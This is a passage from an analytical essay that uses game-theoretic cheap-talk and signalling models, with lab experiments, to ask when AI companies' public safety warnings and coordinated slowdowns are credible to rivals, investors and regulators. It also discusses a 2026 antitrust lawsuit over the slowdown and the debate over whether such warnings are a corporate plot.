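In the subversion case, the developer would be honest with the rival in private. It wants the rival to delay a dangerous release, perhaps because an accident at one company would hurt them all, and it gains nothing by frightening the rival over a safe model. But it wants investors to think the model is safe whether or not it is, because admitting a danger to them lowers its payoff by 5. A public warning would gain it 3 from the rival's delay, for a total of 3 − 5 = −2, while a false reassurance would bring 0. The developer would therefore say "safe" in public in both states, so its statement is no evidence of safety, even when the model is safe. The rival doesn't misread the developer by ignoring that statement, but when the model is dangerous it misses a warning that it would have believed in private.

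Now suppose the developer has enough cash that it loses only 1 by scaring investors. A public warning brings 3 − 1 = 2, so the developer gives it, and in the safe state honesty brings 2 + 4 = 6. Investors still couldn't trust a private assurance, but they can trust a public one because the developer would rather lose 1 with them than mislead the rival. This is one-sided discipline, and it differs from subversion only in the size of w1. Farrell and Gibbons illustrate both cases with a firm that always wants to discourage a rival from entering its market but would be honest with the capital market. Whether the firm's public statements are credible depends on which relationship matters more to it.

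Under mutual discipline, the developer is tempted to tell the rival that a safe model is dangerous, so that the rival releases later, and to tell investors that a dangerous model is safe. Neither audience can therefore believe what the developer says in private. In public, both audiences hear the same message, so a false alarm would drive off investors and a false reassurance would speed up the rival's release. The developer gets 3 − 2 = 1 from honesty if the model is dangerous and −1 + 2 = 1 if it is safe, but 0 from a lie. Farrell and Gibbons see the same pattern in a firm that wants to look profitable to bond-rating agencies and poor to its union.

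Mutual discipline works only because the developer is tempted to exaggerate danger to the rival and understate it to investors. If investors took danger as a sign of a powerful product, the developer would want to exaggerate to both. In that case, shown in the last row of the table, no statement about danger is credible in any setting. Someone judging a public warning should therefore ask which audiences would punish a false one. Knowing that the developer has a commercial interest is not enough to judge the warning, since it has one in all five cases.

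### When vagueness pays better than honesty

A developer may prefer to make no public statements even if they would be credible. With the mutual-discipline numbers, avoiding a dangerous release is worth three times as much to the rival as avoiding a needless delay, while investors weigh their two possible mistakes equally. If both audiences put the chance of danger at 30% and get no further information, the rival delays, because 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 is more than 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and investors fund the project.

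The developer benefits from this disagreement, so it prefers to say nothing whether the model is dangerous or safe. If the model is dangerous, the rival delays and the developer gets 3, compared with 1 from an honest announcement. If the model is safe, investors fund it and the developer gets 2, again compared with 1. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who must choose between two employees for a promotion. Each employee will stay at the firm as long as she thinks she has a chance, so a boss who wants to keep both does not reveal the choice.

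A developer with a safe model would also be silent, so this silence is not a sign of hidden danger. It may still hurt both audiences, who would make better decisions if they knew the truth.

### Why two true messages can cancel out

With two states, a developer that is credible to each audience in private is always credible in public, because private credibility requires all four numbers to be at least 0, and the sum of two such numbers is also at least 0. The reverse does not hold, as mutual discipline shows.

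The guarantee disappears when there are three states. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, a master's thesis at Central European University, extended the model to a sender with three possible types and audiences with three possible actions. The sender can then reveal part of what it knows. It might say truthfully whether the danger is severe, for example, but leave the audience guessing between moderate danger and none. These illustrative numbers meet McLean's conditions:

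| | Severe danger | Moderate danger | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's gain if the rival knows | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Developer's gain if investors know | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| Public sum | −1 | 2 | −1 |

In private, the developer can credibly tell the rival whether the danger is severe. The developer gains 2 by admitting a severe danger and would get 0 by hiding it. It won't admit that a model is harmless, because it would lose 3 by doing so. It therefore says "not severe" whether the danger is moderate or the model is harmless, and the rival prepares for a moderate danger. Investors can learn in private whether the model is harmless, because the developer's incentives are reversed with them.

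A public announcement brings the developer −1 whether it reveals a severe danger (2 − 3) or a harmless model (−3 + 2), so the developer would hide both. It could instead announce only whether the danger was moderate, but it would answer honestly only if "not moderate" led the rival to prepare for the worst and investors to assume the best. If either reacted differently, the developer would again have a reason to lie, and no public statement would be credible. McLean calls this mutual subversion.

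McLean gives the example of an organiser seeking money from two sponsors who share a goal but detest each other's methods. In private, the organiser could truthfully tell each sponsor when the project was the one that sponsor liked best. When both are present, the organiser can only be vague. Both private briefings would be true, although people tend to treat differences between such briefings as a sign of deceit.

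Mutual subversion can occur only when the developer's two private messages are about different things. McLean also proved that a developer that would reveal the same state to both audiences in private can reveal it in public. For example, a developer that would privately tell both the rival and investors about a severe danger can tell everyone.

### What students did in the laboratory

The theory assumes that audiences work out how a second audience changes the sender's incentives. Battaglini and Makarov (2010) tested this assumption in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, using 48 Princeton students in four sessions of 12.

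For the first 18 rounds, a computer put the students in pairs. It tossed a fair coin and showed the result to one student, the sender, who then sent the message "heads" or "tails", which could be false. The other student, the receiver, then chose one of two actions, and the payoffs depended on that action and the coin. In some games the sender gained when the receiver chose correctly, while in others the sender had a reason to mislead. For the next 20 rounds the students played in threes, and each sender sent one message to two receivers. Partners and roles changed at random every round, which made it hard to build a reputation.

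Battaglini and Makarov made each of the five three-person games by combining two of the earlier two-person games, so they could see what a second listener changed. A sender whose messages had nothing to do with the coin would be truthful 50% of the time, and a receiver who ignored the messages would still act as they suggested 50% of the time.

| Game | Theory predicts | Sender told the truth | First receiver believed | Second receiver believed |
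|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 100% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| One-sided discipline | 100% | 92% | 97% | 17% |
| Mutual discipline | 100% | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| Subversion | 50% | 80% | 22% | 69% |
| No communication | 50% | 56% | 55% | 70% |

Senders understood the games well. In all ten comparisons between a private and a public game, their behaviour changed, or stayed the same, as the theory predicted. The effect was clearest under mutual discipline, where senders told the truth 43% and 63% of the time in the two private games and 94% of the time when both receivers were listening.

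Receivers matched the theory in eight of the ten comparisons, but their mistakes are more relevant to AI safety signals. In the one-sided discipline game, the first receiver shared the sender's interests and the second did not. The sender cared more about the first, so the second could safely believe the message, which was true 92% of the time. Second receivers acted on it 17% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that they focused on their own conflict with the sender and forgot that the other receiver kept the sender honest. That can't be the whole explanation, because receivers with the same conflict believed the sender 56% of the time when the message was private. Adding a receiver who gave the sender a reason to be honest made these receivers more suspicious.

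Students playing the first receiver, whose interests matched the sender's, were also too suspicious in the subversion game. They had believed 97% of private messages but acted on only 22% of public ones. If they had ignored the public messages, their choices would have matched about half of them by chance, so they were mostly betting that the message was a lie. Yet it was true four times in five. Senders lost points by being this honest, since at the rates in the table a lie would have earned them about 18 points a round on average and the truth about 7.

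In other games, receivers trusted too much. In the two private games that make up the mutual discipline case, the sender had a reason to lie after only one result of the coin toss. Receivers believed 81% of messages in one game and 85% in the other, far more than were true. Battaglini and Makarov think this kind of conflict is harder to notice, since a receiver who considers only one result of the toss may see no conflict.

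The students improved with practice. In the games that were hardest for the second receiver, that receiver's mistake rate fell by about two percentage points a round. But the students were replaying the same few games and could see the payoffs. An investor reading a developer's warning doesn't know what the developer gains from its rivals' reactions and may never see the same situation twice, so real audiences probably make more of these mistakes than the students did.

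Other experiments suggest that discipline is less powerful. Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues, in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, found that senders were more honest in public than in private, but by much less than theory predicts. Li and Peeters, in *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, dropped the assumption that the audiences don't affect each other. Their sender was an established firm with a reason to understate demand to two companies that might enter its market. The firm's messages were more truthful than theory predicts and the companies learned from them, but entry into the market became no more efficient. AI developers' audiences also affect each other, since the value of an investment in one company depends on what its rivals do.

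### Combining public and private messages

A developer can combine a public statement with private talks. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, studied senders who do this. They replaced the two states with a scale from 0 to 1, which here could measure how dangerous a model is. Each audience chooses a level of caution. The developer wants that level to equal the danger, while an audience with bias b wants it to equal the danger plus b. Investors with b = 0.25 would be more cautious than the developer likes, so the developer is tempted to understate the danger to them.

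In their main examples, every level of danger is equally likely and losses grow with the square of the error. The developer can then tell an audience something credible in private only if that audience's bias is smaller than 0.25 in either direction. In public, the developer behaves as if it faced one audience with the average of the two biases. If the biases are 0 and 0.5, the average is 0.25 and no public statement is credible, although the unbiased audience could have learned everything in private. If the biases are −0.5 and 0.5, the average is 0, and the developer can credibly reveal everything in public but nothing in private. Private talks therefore suit a developer whose audiences are, on average, far from its own view, while public statements suit one whose audiences disagree strongly with each other but are close to its view on average.

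Combining public and private messages can work better than using either alone. Suppose the rival has no bias and investors have a bias of 0.25. The developer first announces publicly whether the danger is above or below about 0.73. If it is above, the developer privately tells the rival the exact level; otherwise, it tells the rival nothing more. The developer's average loss is 0.129, compared with 0.135 for the best purely public method and 0.146 for the best purely private one.

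A developer can make its public announcement more credible by withholding some information from a rival, even one that wants exactly what the developer wants. If the developer privately told the rival everything in every case, only investors would learn from the announcement, and the developer would always shade it to calm them. When the rival also depends on the announcement, the developer can't tell each audience a different lie. In this example, combining private and public messages has an advantage of only about 4% over a purely public statement, so it helps a little but doesn't solve the problem.

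Outsiders can also learn from a meeting without hearing what is said. In another example from Goltsman and Pavlov, a firm meets its lender only when business is very good or very bad. Shareholders see that a meeting is taking place but don't know whether business is good or bad. This arrangement gives both audiences some information in a case where purely public and purely private messages would give them none. An AI developer that called in a government evaluator only after alarming or unusually reassuring test results would send the same kind of signal to anyone who noticed the visit.

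Mutual subversion cannot occur on Goltsman and Pavlov's scale, because if two biases are each small enough for the sender to be honest in private, their average is small too. They note that it can occur if the sender can certify its statements. Mutual subversion therefore depends on the details of the situation, and a developer that cites it as a reason for secrecy should be able to say which details apply.

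### What a private channel costs

In the subversion example, the developer could address the problem by warning its rival privately, but competitors who privately discuss how fast to improve their products may look like a cartel to outsiders.

The labs had been mixing public and private messages before Amodei published his essay. A few days after it appeared, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued those companies and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of American antitrust law, and want triple damages (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

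The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or minutes, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The companies were accused of collusion even though they had acted openly, but a secret agreement might have looked worse if someone had uncovered it.

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem. In his essay he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. The plaintiffs present the request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. The request is weak evidence of a motive to collude, because companies planning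 honest talks about safety would also want legal protection, and a cartel would have less reason to ask for it in a published essay.

The lawsuit also shows that people can believe a warning and still object to what the companies do about it. Stan notes that the plaintiffs do not call the safety concerns fake in their complaint. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they would accept a company slowing down on its own and object only to an agreement among competitors. Better evidence of the companies' sincerity would not answer the objection of their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, who said that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between the most powerful companies controlled its safety.

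The two-audience model can give a rough estimate of how much suspicion would make a private channel not worth using. In the subversion example, there is a 30% chance of danger, and the audiences carry on as usual unless they learn otherwise. Let k be the developer's loss from each private meeting, in legal bills and lost trust. The developer loses k whether it lies or tells the truth, so k affects whether a meeting is worth holding but not whether the developer is honest in it. A regular meeting changes the rival's behaviour only when there is a danger to report, so it is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 to the developer on average. If k is more than 0.9, the developer does better without regular meetings, even though the rival would have believed what it said.

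The developer could save money by meeting the rival only when it had found a danger. Each meeting would then be worth 3. But investors who noticed a meeting could infer that the developer had found a danger, and it would lose 5 with them, just as if it had issued a public warning. A fixed schedule avoids this problem but gives outsiders more meetings to be suspicious of.

Publishing a transcript wouldn't necessarily reassure outsiders. In *Subversive Conversations*, Antic, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2025) show that two parties with common interests can reach the decision they want while a hostile observer follows the whole exchange. The observer still can't tell whether the decision went against him.

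A neutral mediator might do more, and Amodei's essay suggested that the government could play this role. Goltsman and Pavlov found that when both audiences are somewhat more cautious than the sender would like, a mediator can help by adding noise. The developer reports the danger to the mediator, who advises each audience separately and sometimes recommends a high level of caution regardless of the report. Since the audiences know that some of these alarms are random, they react less strongly to them, and the developer has less to fear from reporting a real danger. A government office seems unlikely to issue false alarms on purpose, but the example shows that a mediator can improve honesty as well as reduce legal risk.

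Both uses of a mediator require the companies and the public to accept it as neutral. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Amodei had asked for a narrow one, so either the request had grown or the companies and their critics were describing it differently. The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Officials who see it that way are unlikely to grant the exemption, and the companies would have little reason to trust them as mediators.

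## Inferring motives when restraint has several possible payoffs

The Trump administration inferred a motive when it called the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging". A coordinated slowdown could benefit the companies by preventing an accident, impressing customers or keeping out competitors. Farrell and Gibbons's model can't show which of these the companies wanted, because it covers only talk. Slowing down costs money, and what an audience can learn from it depends on how much of that money the company gets back from everyone else.

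### Adding a second audience's reward

Let g be what a second audience adds to B, the reward for being believed, or takes away from it if g is negative. With c_s and c_t still the costs to a sincere and a strategic developer, the separating condition becomes

c_s ≤ B + g < c_t

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to delay a model, with B = 6, c_s = 4 and c_t = 9 as before. B comes from a regulator who wants to know whether the developer is sincere, and g comes from customers or investors.

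| Second audience | B + g | Sincere developer's gain from delaying | Strategic developer's gain from delaying | Who delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (g = 0) | 6 | 2 | −3 | Only the sincere one |
| Customers impressed by the delay (g = 4) | 10 | 6 | 1 | Both |
| Investors annoyed by the delay (g = −3) | 3 | −1 | −6 | Neither |

The regulator learns nothing in the last two cases, so if it gave the developer a 30% chance of being sincere before, it still does. Subtracting g from the cost of the act gives its net cost. Impressed customers reduce the strategic developer's net cost from 9 to 5, so copying the delay becomes worthwhile. Annoyed investors raise the sincere developer's net cost from 4 to 7, which is more than being believed is worth. With these numbers, the signal works only if g is at least −2 and less than 3.

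A penalty can also make a signal informative again. If the regulator offered a reward of 10, both types would delay. If investors then took away 3, the total would fall to 7, and only the sincere developer would still delay.

The failure is less serious when customers reward caution, because every company delays, even though the regulator can't tell which ones are sincere. A regulator that cares more about preventing accidents than about judging companies might prefer this outcome to a clear signal.

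Outsiders usually don't know g. Suppose the regulator thinks customers are equally likely to pay 4 for the delay or nothing. A sincere developer delays in either case, while a strategic one delays only if customers pay. Seeing a delay should then raise the regulator's estimate that the developer is sincere from 30% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46%.

These calculations assume that the regulator gives the full reward to anyone who delays. A regulator who noticed the copying would probably offer a smaller one, which would discourage some strategic developers from delaying. The signal might therefore be weaker but not worthless.

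### Good deeds done for money or image

Economists have studied the same problem in charity. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, modelled people who volunteer, vote or give blood. Each person may care about the cause, want a material reward, or want to look good. Observers see only how much the person contributes, which reflects all three motives added together. The person chooses a contribution a to maximise

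(v_a + v_y·y)·a − C(a) + μ_a·E(v_a | a, y) − μ_y·E(v_y | a, y)

Here v_a measures how much the person cares about the cause, v_y how much they care about money, y the reward for each unit contributed, and C(a) the cost of contributing a. The other two terms are about reputation. The person wants observers to believe that v_a is high and v_y is low, and μ_a and μ_y measure how much they want each. For an AI developer, a could be weeks of delay, v_a its concern about harm, and y the business it wins for each week it waits.

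Observers who see an unusually large contribution have to decide how much of the extra motivation came from caring about the cause. If the two traits are unrelated and follow bell curves, the right fraction is

ρ(y) = 1 / (1 + y²σ_y²/σ_a²)

where σ_a and σ_y measure how much people differ in each trait. If people differ equally in both, the fraction is 1 when there is no reward, 0.5 when the reward is 1 and 0.2 when it is 2. A sincere contributor loses credit here without having done anything wrong, because observers can't tell who would have contributed for nothing.

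The loss also depends on how the two traits are correlated. With a reward of 0.5, the fraction is 0.8 if they are uncorrelated and about 0.71 if their correlation is 0.5. If the correlation is −0.5, so that people who care more about the cause tend to care less about money, the fraction stays at 1. Two observers who agree on how profitable a delay was can therefore discount it differently if only one of them thinks safety-minded developers are less greedy than others.

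Rewards can even reduce contributions, because people who wanted to look generous no longer do once they are paid. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment in which Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52% of women and 28% of men agreed. A payment of about $7 cut the women's rate to 30%, while the men's rose to 37%, which was not a statistically significant change. When people could give the payment to charity, the women's rate returned to 53%. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that women cared more about being compassionate in their own and others' eyes. The experiment didn't measure that concern directly, and companies may not respond as blood donors do, but the women's return to 53% is what one would expect if payment had made donating seem less generous.

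A developer could give up the commercial benefit of its caution to show that profit wasn't its motive, for instance by turning down a contract it won through a delay. This may not work, because observers can suspect that someone who conspicuously refuses a reward is doing it for their image.

Publicity gives people more reason to do good, but if observers don't know who craves attention, they suspect that good deeds are for show. Bénabou and Tirole point out that anonymous gifts are typically less than 1% of donations and that people admire them most. By the same reasoning, if a developer kept a delay quiet and outsiders discovered it later, that would be better evidence of concern than a delay it announced.

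### When an act reveals two traits at once

In the model in *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), an agent's "natural action" is what it would do if it had no reason to impress anyone. The paper focuses on differences in "gaming ability", or how easily agents can go beyond their natural action. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information* gives skill at manipulation and willingness to cheat as examples of this ability. A developer whose next model isn't ready has a lot of it, since it can announce a long delay and give up almost nothing.

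Suppose Developer A would delay a model by six weeks if nobody were watching and Developer B by three, but B can exaggerate its caution twice as easily. When the stakes are low, A adds one week and B adds two, for delays of seven and five weeks. When the stakes are three times as high, A adds three weeks and B adds six, so both delay by nine. At five times the original stakes, A delays by 11 weeks and B by 13. These invented numbers show how, as the stakes rise, longer delays can come to reflect skill at appearing cautious more than actual caution.

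Frankel and Kartik found that higher stakes generally make actions more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural actions. They also found that showing an action to more observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. For example, a regulator might learn more from a delay that only it knew about than from one that customers, investors and journalists could also see.

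In Frankel and Kartik's model, extra observers reward the same behaviour, so they strengthen the temptation to exaggerate. Under mutual discipline, a second audience weakens that temptation because it punishes the lie that the first one encourages.

### Two audiences and one piece of evidence

Most safety acts give some evidence of the sender's motive but don't settle it, so audiences have to judge how strongly to react. They can use Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each motive by the chance that a sender with that motive would act this way, then dividing by the sum of these products over all motives.

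Suppose a developer calls for a slowdown, and the chance that it would do so is 0.8 if it is sincere, 0.6 if it is advertising and 0.4 if it wants to capture its regulator.

| | Sincere | Advertising | Seeking capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting audience, before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Trusting audience, after | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Suspicious audience, before | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Suspicious audience, after | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

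The trusting audience's probability of sincerity rises from 0.50 to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.40 + 0.18 + 0.08) = 0.61. The suspicious audience's rises from 0.10 to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.30 + 0.16) = 0.15. Although both audiences become more trusting and neither has misread the signal, the gap between them grows from 40 to 46 percentage points.

The suspicious audience also becomes more convinced that the developer is advertising. The evidence counts most heavily against capture, so some of the probability this audience had assigned to capture shifts to advertising. A critic who becomes more certain that a safety announcement was marketing may therefore have reasoned correctly, even if the announcement was also evidence of sincerity.

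The audiences move further apart if they disagree about what a sincere company would do. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own models. Someone who agrees might put the chance that a sincere company would publish such an essay at 0.2, because it would cut back its own work first, and the chances that a company motivated by advertising or capture would publish one at 0.8 and 0.6. With the suspicious audience's priors, the essay would then lower the probability of sincerity from 0.10 to 0.03. The trusting audience, using the original chances, would still raise its probability of sincerity to 0.61.

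A defender of Amodei could reply that a company in a race does little to make the world safer by stopping alone, so a sincere company would ask all the companies to slow down together. The two sides disagree about how sincere companies behave under competition, and more evidence about Amodei's character would not resolve that.

Two audiences' beliefs can even move in opposite directions after the same act of restraint when they agree on how likely each kind of developer is to perform it. Suppose that probability is 0.6 for a sincere developer, 0.8 for an advertiser and 0.4 for one seeking capture, and that both audiences start with a probability of 0.5 that the developer is sincere. One audience initially gives advertising 0.4 and capture 0.1, and its belief in sincerity falls to 0.45. The other gives advertising 0.1 and capture 0.4, and its belief rises to 0.56. Advertisers are more likely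 than sincere developers to perform the act, and developers seeking capture are less likely to, so its effect depends on which of these alternatives the audience initially thought more likely.

### What a sender should expect evidence to do

A developer facing suspicious audiences may wonder whether more evidence would help. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) modeled two people who disagree about how likely something is but agree on how to interpret the evidence. They proved that each person expects the evidence, on average, to bring the other's belief closer to their own prior, and more informative evidence to bring it closer still.

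Suppose the chief executive of an AI company thinks there is a 90% chance that the company will keep its safety promises when they become expensive, and a critic thinks the chance is 20%. They agree that outside evaluators would give a clean report to 80% of companies that will keep their promises and 30% of companies that won't. A clean report would raise the critic's estimate to 40%, and a bad one would lower it to about 7%.

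The chief executive gives a clean report a 75% chance, so she expects the critic's estimate to average 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 7%, or about 32%. The critic gives a clean report only a 40% chance. On average, he expects his own estimate to stay at 20% and hers to fall from 90% to about 82%. Both expect the report to narrow their disagreement, mostly by changing the other's estimate.

Now suppose better evaluators give clean reports to 95% of companies that will keep their promises and 5% of those that won't. The chief executive now expects the critic's estimate to rise to about 71%. If she believes her own figure, she has good reason to want the better evaluators, though she may worry about cost or trade secrets.

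The theorem holds only on average, so a particular report can still widen the disagreement. The theorem also requires both sides to agree on what the report would mean. If the critic thinks the evaluators would give the company a clean report whatever they found, because they depend on it for access, a clean report won't change his view. The company would do better to ask him beforehand which evaluators and results he would accept.

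Kartik and colleagues also found that better outside information gives a sender less reason to send a false signal, because the sender expects that information to correct the false impression. Embedded evaluators could therefore make a company's other safety signals more credible. But when disclosing evidence is burdensome, a company may disclose less because it expects other sources to correct an unfairly low opinion of it, and the audience can end up knowing less than it would have learned from one source.

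### Testing the case against a corporate plot

In October 2026, a month after Amodei's essay, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argued in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that AI companies' warnings are not a scheme to make money. He described three suspected schemes: advertising, regulatory capture, and distracting people from problems such as plagiarism and water use. He called all of these theories "clearly false" because unaffiliated experts are just as worried, the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and the schemes would be "incredibly dumb".

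Readers can test each reason by estimating its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the warnings are sincere divided by the chance of seeing it if they are a scheme. A ratio of 1 would leave their confidence in sincerity unchanged, while a ratio of 9 would raise it from 10% to 50%.

Companies might have invented a danger they don't believe in, or they might be exploiting a danger that many people honestly fear. Evidence that is very unlikely if they invented the danger can be quite likely if they are exploiting an existing fear.

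#### Unaffiliated experts

Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that in the previous round, in 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development.

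Worried people might be more willing to answer such surveys, and self-selection can make a big difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees of an event at Harvard University gave an average risk estimate of 50.5% beforehand, compared with 16.2% among researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, but AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader, explains that the invitation did not mention risk. Researchers who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI had a median estimate of 5%, the same as the whole group. The medians in industry and academia were also at least 5%. Self-selection may have affected the exact figures, but it probably didn't create the concern.

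The estimates are rough, and "concern" covers very different outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results within five years under business as usual. A loss of more than $100 billion could count as a catastrophe in that study. This is far less severe than extinction, but close to the botnet damage that Amodei warned of in September.

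Amodei's published estimates also resemble those of prominent scientists outside the companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists him at 10% to 25%, Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%. It lists Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, at under 0.01%. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so running one doesn't always lead people to emphasize the danger.

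All this makes it very unlikely that the companies invented the danger. It is much weaker evidence that they aren't exploiting it (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), because a company looking for a frightening story would naturally choose one that independent scientists already believed.

Alexander also counts people who left AI companies to warn others. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he quit OpenAI, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. This is good evidence that Kokotajlo was sincere, but not that his former employers were. Such people also aren't fully independent. Alexander says that Hinton had no affiliation with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he quit to warn people.

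Former employees are more useful as witnesses to what executives say in private. Jacob Coxon wrote, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but that he heard the same people express fear. If the warnings were mainly advertising, executives would probably sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon is only one witness, and he wanted people to take the danger seriously, but this kind of evidence can distinguish sincere companies from exploitative ones.

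*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, adds some evidence that safety warnings are sincere. The signatories asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing automated AI development. A marketing scheme would have had to recruit or fool many of them. However, employees who own shares would also profit from successful advertising, so their signatures are less informative than a resignation.

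#### Warnings that came before the companies

Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, he said he hoped AI organisations could cooperate on safety as more joined the field. He also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body. According to a *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, didn't understand how this would help the company beat its competitors.

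Amodei had no company of his own to advertise in 2017, and his 2026 plan looks a lot like the one Hedley remembers. Brockman's reaction also suggests that a colleague who was looking for a commercial advantage in the earlier plan couldn't find one. But this evidence rests on Hedley's memory, and a slowdown may be worth more to Anthropic as a leader in 2026 than it was to OpenAI in 2017.

The main objection to treating early warnings as evidence of sincerity is that founders are not a random sample. People who thought AI could transform or destroy the world were more likely to start AI companies, and to attract employees and investors who agreed. Many founders would then have given early warnings, including any who later became cynical. Suppose 90% of founders who are sincere today gave early warnings. If only 10% of strategic founders did, the likelihood ratio is 9, and an early warning should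 raise a 10% estimate that a founder is sincere to 50%. If 60% of strategic founders did, the ratio is 1.5 and the estimate should rise only to about 14%.

People's stated views also change over time. In February 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and in a 2024 essay the only specific downside he named was disruption to jobs. In September 2026 he agreed with Amodei about pacing the frontier. Altman may have revised his views as he learned more about the technology, or he may have adjusted his public statements to suit his company. His warnings became milder as OpenAI grew, which doesn't fit well with the claim that he was using extinction to sell its products. The change also shows that his 2015 statement is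 an unreliable guide to his later ones.

#### Whether the schemes would be foolish

If a company that wanted money would be foolish to warn about extinction, a company that gives such warnings is much more likely to be sincere. This argument could be powerful. In the Bayesian example, if the chance of calling for a slowdown fell to 0.1 for both an advertiser and a company seeking regulatory capture, the suspicious audience's probability that the company is sincere would rise from 0.10 to 0.47.

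Some evidence suggests that warnings hurt those who issue them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" after its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* replies that a sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't make an enemy of the federal government. The 2026 call for a slowdown led to an antitrust lawsuit within a week.

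Leaders of many of the largest technology firms have played down the risk of extinction from AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called them "overhyped" in 2018. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. In 2014 Zuckerberg had reportedly tried to persuade Elon Musk to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want policymakers to think that companies like Facebook would cause harm. If talk of extinction were an easy way to make money, more of these executives would probably have tried it. Musk was one exception. Another was Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction.

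But a strategy that would be foolish for Meta can still make sense for Anthropic. A company that sells advertisements or chips gains little from a reputation for caution, while one that sells AI models to businesses may gain customers and recruits from it. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, the firms may differ in gaming ability. So the larger firms' silence is good evidence against an industry-wide scheme but weaker evidence against one by the companies that gave the warnings. A scheme that turned out badly may also have looked clever when it began, since executives could not have known how Sacks or the courts would respond.

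The critics have interests too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups, wanting AI to stay unregulated, promoted the claim that safety warnings are a paid campaign. He accepts that well-funded groups also promote the warnings. An accusation, like a warning, can have several payoffs, so the accusers' motives are a reason to check their evidence but not to believe the companies.

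Some criticism doesn't depend on motives. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and more concentrated in a few companies. That could be true even if every warning were sincere, so Alexander's argument doesn't count against it.

#### Adding up the evidence

Alexander's reasons would be more persuasive together than separately, but only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose the experts' concern and the founders' early warnings each have a likelihood ratio of 3, and the foolishness of the schemes has a ratio of 2. If all three are independent, their combined ratio is 18, which would raise a critic's credence from 10% to 67%. But if the experts and the founders got their concern from the same small community, including both would count the same evidence twice. Leaving one out lowers the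 combined ratio to 6, which would raise the critic's credence to only 40%.

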